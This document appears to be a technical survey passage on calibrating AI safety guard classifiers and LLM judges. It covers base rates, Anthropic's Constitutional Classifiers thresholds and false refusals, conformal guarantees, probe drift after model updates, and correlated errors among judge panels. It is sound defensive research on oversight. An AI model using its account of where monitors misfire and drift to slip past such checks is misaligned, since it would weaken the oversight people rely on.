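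Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that guards are overconfident because their training rewards them only for getting one label token right, which a few telltale words may be enough to predict. When they revealed a prompt to several guards a little at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it could reverse the verdict. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works from a model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the message is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

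s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and σ(s) is the probability that the message is unsafe if safe and unsafe messages are equally common. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a recent guard of the usual kind.

The best calibrated of the newer guards reads both text and images and writes only a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for this guard, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A guard that reasoned before its verdict was much harder to adjust, because 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. If 3% of harmless messages share the top score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of the harmless messages. When the operator allowed the reasoning guard to flag only 1% of harmless messages, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches.

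### Rare harm and the meaning of a flag

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful messages that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The table shows how a hypothetical filter might perform at three thresholds on a million messages, 100 of which are harmful.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
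|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 99 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 13.8% |

At the middle threshold, the filter raises about 5,100 flags, and 95 of them are right. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This filter is 190 times as likely to flag a harmful message as a harmless one, but only 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, so about 2% of its flags are right. On a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, 99.5% of its flags would be right.

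The same arithmetic undoes calibration. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set, so that 99% of the messages with a P(unsafe) of 0.99 are harmful. The odds are 99 to 1. In traffic where one message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/9,999, which gives about 0.01 to 1. Only about 1% of the messages with that score are then harmful. In general,

odds in traffic = odds on the test set × (π / (1 − π)) / (π₀ / (1 − π₀)),

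where π₀ is the share of harmful messages in the test set. For LLaDA-Guard, whose formula assumes a share of one half, the operator would add log(π / (1 − π)), or −9.2 in this example, to the score s.

The correction assumes that harmful messages look the same in the test set and in traffic, and that harmless ones do too. Most harmless messages in traffic are easier to recognise than those in test sets such as XSTest, which include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A smaller share of real harmless messages therefore gets high scores, so the corrected figure of 1% is probably too low.

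An operator can decide when to block a message by combining its corrected probability of harm with the losses from each kind of error. The operator in the earlier example lost 50 by letting a harmful message through and 5 by blocking a harmless one. With no reviewers available, blocking loses less on average when the probability of harm is above 5/55, or 9.1%. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a guard calibrated on balanced data has to give a message a score of about 99.9% for its corrected probability to reach 9.1%.

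ECE is also a poor guide in real traffic. A classifier that called every message safe with 99.99% confidence would have an ECE of zero in this example but would catch no harmful messages. The TPR is measured only on harmful messages and the FPR only on safe ones, so neither changes when harmful messages become rarer. Developers who publish their thresholds use these rates to set them.

### How Anthropic chose its thresholds

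*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

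The researchers set the thresholds of an early prototype for security alone, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, they tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most attempts to extract dangerous information within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points more refusals than the unguarded model on longer conversations from the WildChat collection
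- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark for refusals of harmless prompts

With the classifiers, the system blocked over 95% of new attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, with a standard error of about 0.09 points. Some of the 19 may have been harmful, but if harm is rare, the refusal rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal.

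The false-positive rate was much higher on chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 26% of those in the graduate-level GPQA. Of 1,000 chemistry questions from real users in WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of protection.

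An operator could raise the threshold for chemistry, but this would let through more harmful requests on the topic the classifiers exist to guard. Some extra flags are also justified if dangerous requests are concentrated in chemistry, because a given score is then more likely to indicate real harm there than elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues describe one threshold for messages and one for replies, with no adjustment for topic or language. A filter that scores harmless messages higher in one language than another will refuse more of them at a common threshold. To check for this, an operator would need a sample of harmless messages in each language.

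### Scores that change while the reply is being written

After each token, the classifier that reads replies estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold. The highest estimate so far therefore determines whether the system stops the reply, and a long harmless reply has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one.

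These estimates can be calibrated and still be high when the text so far is harmless. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them later turns harmful. After that paragraph, a calibrated estimate of the chance that the whole reply will be harmful is 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, which weights the training loss towards the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm. The classifier can then keep its score low until harmful text appears. The system also averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't stop a reply. The resulting score is a poor estimate of the chance that the whole reply is harmful, but this doesn't matter because the researchers set the threshold by measuring refusals.

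*ProbGuard* (2026) instead tries to estimate the risk early in a reply, before the harmful text exists, and tests the estimate with the Brier score and ECE. Its calibration targets come from the output distributions of the language models that write the replies, so they depend on which model writes the rest of the text. The same is true of the targets for verifiers that predict whether a solver will succeed.

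### Two-stage filters

Cunningham and colleagues also reduced the compute their classifiers need by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and running a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, and it has to be low because any harmful exchange the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

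The first stage of the final system is a linear probe on Claude's own activations, and the second is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system ran on real traffic throughout December 2025 without acting on its verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The base rate is also higher at the second stage. If the probe caught 99 of the 100 harmful messages in the earlier example and escalated 5.5% of the million, the second stage would receive 55,000 messages, 99 of them harmful. The harmful share would be 18 times the original, so a probability calibrated on all traffic would be too low for the escalated messages.

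The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. The cost is relative to the first.

| System | Cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both fine-tuned language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

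Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper. The 0.073% for their own version of the older design is a fairer comparison, and it shows that most of the improvement is in reduced compute. For the second and third systems, they set the threshold so that the main classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but production refusals were under 0.04%. The public dataset predicted the rate in real traffic only to within a factor of two or three.

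A probe can also decide clear cases on its own, both harmful and harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the probe two thresholds and sends only the cases between them to a prompted language model. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and costs more. The paper also keeps separate error rates for different kinds of input, including harmless prompts that tend to trigger false alarms, so a low error rate on an easy category can't hide a high one on another. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filter instead uses a fast classifier to find conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and sends only those to a more expensive check.

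### ConformalGuard and tuning on a validation set

All these thresholds come from observed rates on a sample, without a formal guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, add one from conformal prediction. The operator collects n messages known to be harmless and scores them. For a new message with score s, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of harmless messages that scored s or higher) / (n + 1).

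If 12 of 2,000 harmless messages scored at least as high as the new one, p = 13/2,001 = 0.0065. An operator who acts only when p is at most 0.01 will act on at most 1% of harmless messages on average, provided that new harmless messages come from the same source as the 2,000. The p-value is calculated without harmful examples, so the base rate doesn't affect this guarantee. It isn't the probability that the message is harmful. Bista and colleagues attach stronger actions to smaller p-values. For example, the system clears a message if p is above 0.10 and blocks it if p is 0.005 or less, and staff can undo the block.

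The method was tested on 39,935 public emails, using three models that scored how suspicious each email was. It was compared with a threshold tuned on a separate validation set. Both methods had a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Distinct scores | FPR, tuned | Recall, tuned | FPR, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
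| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the tuned threshold, because neither can separate emails that have the same score.

The 4% false positive rate for Claude may be weaker evidence for the conformal method than it looks. Sampling error can't explain it, because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, and a 1% limit allows 17. The likelier cause is how ties were handled. With 11 distinct scores, many legitimate emails can share the score at the 99th percentile, and flagging that score flags them all. If so, counting the flagged emails in the validation set would have exposed the problem.

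With ties counted properly, the conformal rule hardly differs from a simple 1% limit on the observed rate. On 2,000 legitimate emails, the conformal rule allows 19 to score at or above the threshold, and the simple limit allows 20. The conformal guarantee, like SCOPE's, holds only on average. The stricter binomial test that Jung and colleagues applied to judges would allow 13 at 90% confidence.

The conformal rule needs at least 99 harmless examples to flag anything at a 1% limit, because p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A limit of 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's production system, would take at least 1,999. Small samples also give thresholds that vary more. With 100 examples, the FPR for BERT averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some samples must have led to thresholds with an FPR above 1%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples.

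The guarantee doesn't cover recall either, and GPT-4o's recall of 56.4% would be too low for most uses. Averaging three replies per email raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed at 0.5%. So most of the difficulty came from coarse scores, as it did with the reasoning guard whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1.

The experiment used spam and phishing emails instead of chatbot conversations, and it also tested what happens when the source of the emails changes. When the legitimate emails used for calibration and testing came from different collections, BERT's false positive rate rose to 2.1%, about twice the 1% target. If two sources of harmless messages differ by a total variation distance of ε, the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate rises from α to α + ε, so a distance of 0.01 is enough to double a 1% limit.

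### When the guarded model changes

The threshold can also fail when the chatbot changes, even if the messages stay the same. A probe like Anthropic's first stage reads the activations of the chatbot it guards, and updating the chatbot changes those activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the models, kept the probes and thresholds fixed, and measured the rate of harmless prompts flagged.

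In the first of two sets of tests, the false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes' ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts changed by at most 0.0058 in these cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If the harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of them lie above a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of them above that threshold, but the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones.

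A check on discrimination therefore misses the problem, and a rule based on it flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim's alternative runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate the share above the threshold. It flagged 91.8% of the cases with a doubled or halved FPR and cleared 89.8% of the others. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts, without any new labels, brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Measuring how many harmful prompts the new threshold catches still requires labelled harmful prompts.

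## Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

A developer who has fitted a recalibration map on one task would like to reuse it on the next without collecting more labels. People disagree about whether a score means the same thing when the task changes, so some would recalibrate once and keep the map, while others would trust it only on the task that supplied its labels.

Suppose a map has learned from one task that a raw score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of being right.

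| Task | Raw score | Probability from the map | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| New | 0.9 | 80% | 60% |

On the new task, the calibration map overstates accuracy by 20 points. If an uncaught error costs between 2.5 and 5 times as much as a review, the review rule will accept these verdicts when it should send them to a person.

### How a score changes its meaning

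Calibration can fail to carry over to a new task because the mix of easy and hard cases changes, much as best-of-n changes the mix of prompts behind a score. Suppose the verdicts a judge gives with 0.9 confidence are right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If the easy share of these verdicts falls from three-quarters to one-quarter, their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The opposite shift, from harder to easier cases, probably explains why probes that learned their confidence on PPE were underconfident about easy RewardBench verdicts.

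A developer who can tell easy cases from hard ones can correct for the change in mix without new labels. The method, called importance weighting, multiplies each old example by its type's share of the new task divided by that type's share of the old one. Here the weights are 1/3 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, so the weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 1/3 × 90% + 0.25 × 3 × 50% = 60%.

A judge's calibration is harder to correct when the answers come from a new model. A stronger model may make less obvious mistakes, so the judge gives more wrong answers a 0.9, and the old examples may contain nothing similar to reweight. The calibration of guard models differed greatly between chatbots.

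New raters change which verdicts count as correct. If the first group of raters agrees with 80% of the verdicts the judge gives with 0.9 confidence, and a second group, which prefers shorter answers, agrees with 60%, then a calibration map fitted to the first group will be wrong for the second, even on identical answers. An update to the judge can change its scores. These changes also break the guarantees from conformal prediction.

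### An audit of 1,176 transfers

In September 2026 Afrin and Shihab measured how often a calibration map fitted on one task helps on another. They used eight tasks: grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, dialogue summaries, programming, questions that invite common misconceptions, and multi-step reasoning. A small Qwen model answered 40 questions from each task, and graders gave each answer a single score between 0 and 1 for correctness.

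The thirteen graders were eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maps were one-dimensional, meaning they turned the grader's number into a probability without using the question. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another. They kept the second task's other 16 answers as a separate labelled sample, so they never used the same label both to predict a map's success and to measure it.

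Eight tasks make 56 ordered pairs, which gives 448 transfers for the eight small graders, 224 for the next four and 56 for Claude. A second set of answers, from a small Llama model, added 448 more. The table shows the first 448. Its last column is the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse.

| Map | Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
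| Temperature, one other task | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt, one other task | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic, one other task | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature, seven other tasks | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |

Temperature scaling carried over best, but even its Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a grader would get by always reporting 50%. The transferred temperatures therefore helped mainly by moving extreme scores toward 50%, which is safe on almost any task when the grader is badly overconfident, but they did not make the probabilities informative enough to act on.

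Platt scaling probably did worse because its offset is fitted to how often answers are right on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, its slope fell almost to zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability. If 90% of answers are right on the old task and 30% are right on the new one, reporting 90% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.57 on the new task.

Better graders gained less from a recalibration map fitted on another task. For the four larger open models, Platt scaling worsened the average score from 0.299 to 0.317 and hurt in 55% of transfers. Claude's score worsened from 0.232 to 0.284. This counts against recalibrating once and reusing the map, because developers today would choose graders closer to these than to a 2-billion-parameter model.

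Temperature scaling cannot change how graders rank answers, so discrimination stayed at 0.611, and the graders separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. Discrimination also differed between the two tasks of a pair by 0.117 on average, though random variation in samples of 24 answers would produce some of that difference.

A better Brier score did not lead to better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab accepted a grader's score when its confidence was at least 0.5 and counted a loss of 0.5 for each case deferred. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%. The extra deferrals account for 0.185 of the increase. Deferring every case would have given a loss of 0.5, so even the raw scores did not help with this decision. The exact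 figures are doubtful because a threshold of 0.5 implies a loss of 1 for each accepted error, and the average loss could then be at most 0.685 with 37% of scores accepted.

The audit's sample is effectively much smaller than 1,176, because the same 40 answers per task appear in many transfers. The answers also came from very small models, and on two tasks the labels are weak. Most labels for the summaries came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a simple word-overlap rule agreed with the labels on only 32.5% of the summaries.

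### Why the accuracy gap is a poor guide

Afrin and Shihab prove that the difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one can't settle whether a developer should keep the calibration map. Accuracy here means the share of answers that are right, whatever scores the grader gives them. Their proof uses a grader that scores half of the answers 0.25 and half 0.75.

| Task | Right at 0.25 | Right at 0.75 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
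|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New, first case | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New, second case | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

The accuracy gap is zero in both new cases, but the map still works only in the first. In the second, its probabilities are exactly backwards.

A calibration map may still work on a new task where far fewer answers are right. The average calibration error is at least the difference between the share of answers that are right and the average probability from the map. Suppose both are 80% on the old task, and the share of right answers falls to 60% on the new one. If the average probability only falls to 78%, the error is at least 18 points. If it also falls to 60%, because the grader gave the new answers lower scores, this lower bound is zero.

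The data are consistent with the proof. The correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score from a transferred Platt map was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and on the Llama model's answers it was 0.09. The grader's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled answers from the new task was a better predictor on both sets of answers.

Unlabelled data can't replace labels from the new task without assumptions. If every answer on the new task looks alike and gets the same score, either 25% or 75% of them might be right, and any single probability is at least 25 points off in one of the two cases. Importance weighting assumes that similar cases have the same chance of being right and that the tasks overlap. It worked on artificial data that met both conditions. On the real tasks, a classifier could tell one task's questions from another's almost perfectly, so the old examples did not resemble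 the new ones, and the weighted calibration map did no better than the unweighted one.

### How many labels a new task needs

Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume that each dataset needs its own fit. In *SAJA*, their method from Microsoft, one prompt asks the judge to score seven qualities, such as accuracy and coherence, from 1 to 5. Another version splits these qualities into more detailed criteria. A small statistical model then learns to predict the human rating from the scores. It typically needs 100 to 500 human labels and trains in under a minute. The prompt stays the same across tasks of one type.

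On SummEval's summaries, the judge's raw overall mark had a typical error of 1.46 points against human ratings. A one-dimensional isotonic map reduced this to 0.52, and a model that used all the marks reduced it to 0.42, so most of the improvement came from correcting the level of the marks. The isotonic map raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.67 to 0.70, while the model that used all the marks raised it to 0.81, because a map with several inputs can reorder the summaries.

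On SummEval, a fifth of the training labels (about 250) gave a correlation of 0.78. Kola and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit, but their MT-Bench result doesn't support this. On MT-Bench, a fifth of the labels gave a discrimination of 0.46, worse than guessing, and half gave 0.75. Platt scaling on the difference between the two overall marks reached 0.88, above the full method's 0.82 with every label, though the full method was more accurate (86% against 78%). A model with many inputs can need far more labels than Platt scaling, which has two parameters.

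Temperature scaling has only one parameter and needs few labels. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on 16 labeled answers from the new task, it gave an average Brier score of 0.243 and made 9% of transfers worse. They contrast that 9% with the 34% that transferred Platt scaling made worse, but this compares two different methods. Transferred temperature scaling made 13% worse, and the intervals for the 9% and 13% overlap widely.

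Labels from the new task mattered more for the stronger graders. With Platt scaling fitted on 16 of these labels, the four larger models' Brier score was 0.181, against 0.317 with the transferred map. Claude's was 0.180 against 0.284, and no transfer was made worse. Fitting the offset on the new task helped, although an offset carried over from another task had done harm.

Sixteen labels are still too few to support a strict acceptance threshold. If 60% of the answers are right, an estimate from 16 labels has a standard error of 12 points, and the binomial test for a 10% error limit can't pass with that few. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that fitting a slope and an offset for each criterion broke down with five labelled items, probably because all five can have the same rating. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) improved agreement on 29 tasks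 with small labelled sets, but also found that some judges never gave a negative verdict on some tasks. Recalibrating those verdicts can lower the judge's confidence overall but can't identify the answers that people would reject.

### After a judge update

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether a newer judge is simply better or stricter, as developers often assume. They compared versions across three updates of open models, using the same prompt and the same 348 research proposals, which were based on submissions to machine learning conferences. The table gives the results on the proposals outside a small constructed set, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the scores.

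| Update | Average shift | Change in the top 30% | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (uncertain) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is sampling noise, since a judge's selection also changes when it scores the same proposals twice. The update added 12 points of turnover beyond that noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

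A calibration map fitted on the old Qwen judge would give inflated quality estimates for the new version because the new version is more lenient. Refitting can remove that average error, but on both Qwen and Gemma, a straight line from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation across proposals in how much the score changed. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A constant shift can't describe that pattern. A steeper line could in principle, but it did not fit well either.

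A calibration map can't fix the new Mistral judge's scores on this task, because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a user who read only those would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on code reviews the same model separated good from bad normally.

Replacing one commercial judge with another can make marking stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested on essay marking, while agreement with human marks clearly rose in two and fell in two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing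 size and successive MiniMax releases. Between neighbouring models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved accuracy. Knowing that a new judge is larger or more recent therefore gives no basis for adjusting an old calibration map without new data.

### Checks before relying on a map

For a new task, the useful check that takes the least work is to label a small random sample from that task and compare the Brier scores of the raw scores, the old map and a newly fitted map on answers not used for fitting. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects an old map when there is strong evidence that its calibration error exceeds a limit, but with 1,024 labels it rejected only 13% of the bad maps. Those labels would be better used to fit a new map. Without labels from the new task, a temperature fitted on several earlier tasks is a safer stopgap than a Platt map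 fitted on one of them, at least for weak and overconfident graders.

For a judge update, Zhang and Yang propose scoring a fixed set of labelled examples with both versions, about 200 calls in all, and asking three things in order:

1. Do more than half of the scores fall on one value, or does the new judge barely separate good examples from flawed ones? If so, don't deploy it.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second run? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
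3. Do more than 10% of the examples cross the acceptance threshold? If so, recalibrate.

They chose these limits by convention after seeing some of the data. On the larger set of proposals, all three open-model updates fail the second test, including Qwen's, which they describe as mainly a shift in level. The third step helped with GPT-5.5, where a map fitted on the fixed set cut the share of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold from 33% to 19%.

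A provider may also change a judge without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this by having the current judge rescore one human-labelled example after every fifth new answer. The examples stay fixed, so any new gap between the judge's marks and the human ones must come from the judge. A running product starts at 1 and is multiplied after each rescoring by 1 + λ × (old average gap − new gap), where λ depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the product's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li tracks ten products, one for each direction of change on each of five rating scales, so the chance that any of them raises a false alarm by reaching 100 is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

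In simulated streams of 1,200 answers, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised marks by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled examples, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 answers. With 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every rescoring raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's method measures only average gaps. The new judge's average mark for correctness differed from the old judge's by only 0.008, but the two gave the same mark on only 70% of answers, so a user who depends on individual verdicts also needs the ranking test.

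## Whether several judges know their errors better than one

A developer without labels for a new task can still put the same question to several judges and count the votes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

The size of the majority would also be a good confidence score. Now suppose that one case in ten fools all five judges, and that on the other cases each judge errs independently 11% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the probability that the majority is right, given how the votes split, is different.

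| Vote | Right, independent errors | Right, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| 4–1 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 3–2 | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| All cases | 94.2% | 89.0% |

Shared errors remove more than a third of the gain in accuracy and damage the confidence score even more. A unanimous verdict is now less reliable than a 3–2 split, because every case that all the judges get wrong ends in a unanimous vote. A team that sent every split vote to a person would review 40% of the cases and find fewer than one in ten of the majority's errors.

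### How often models fail together

If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ, the votes of n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the example ρ is 0.44, so five judges count as 1.8. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, and more judges of the same kind soon stop helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between the judges on its panel, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.21 between ten open-weight judges on RewardBench, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model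 family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

A panel of judges looks more useful when compared with the average single judge than with the best one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares panels with the average judge on sentiment and toxicity ratings. Bias fell steadily as the panel grew from one judge to five, with the largest drop from adding the second. *SLMJury* (2026) compares panels with the best single judge. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and its best judge 89.55%. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still gain from a panel, since it protects against picking a bad one.

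*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 other entries on a second leaderboard, with 12,032 questions, it was 42% against 13%. Pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But whatever the cause, shared errors mislead a user who takes agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct.

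Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, and the weaker model also misses every question the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions the judge misses, the judge marks the weaker model at 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72%. A model better than the judge loses marks, since the judge rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both patterns, and the inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

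Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c is the observed agreement, calculated from the models' probabilities for every option, and c₀ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, c₀ is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a κ of 0.28.

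Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without a reference solution. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

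They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. All of these models predate February 2025, and the study shows a correlation but doesn't establish its cause.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Agreement is most informative when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve a problem once, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions that one of the models had written. On 674 Olympiad problems, this choice was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions and 62.2% for a single model that scored them.

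All four models settled on the same wrong answer in none of 60 AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Liu calls this share the shared-error floor, because no threshold on agreement can detect these errors. For M models with average accuracy a, error correlation ρ and a probability s that a wrong model gives the common wrong answer, the floor is

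sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

A judge choosing between two answers has only one way to be wrong, so s is 1 and judges who are wrong always agree with each other. For five judges with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the floor, which is the chance that all five are wrong together, is 3.9%. It would be 0.03% if they were independent. Liu's favourable results for solvers therefore carry over poorly to pairwise judges.

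*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The rank correlation between agreement among the 50 answers and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason first, 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

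Those figures concern repeated answers from one model. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of 15 questions, about twice the rate expected from each model's habits in choosing options. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 questions and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result was not statistically significant. All four models missed six of the questions, but Ding warns that some GPQA items appear to have wrong answer keys.

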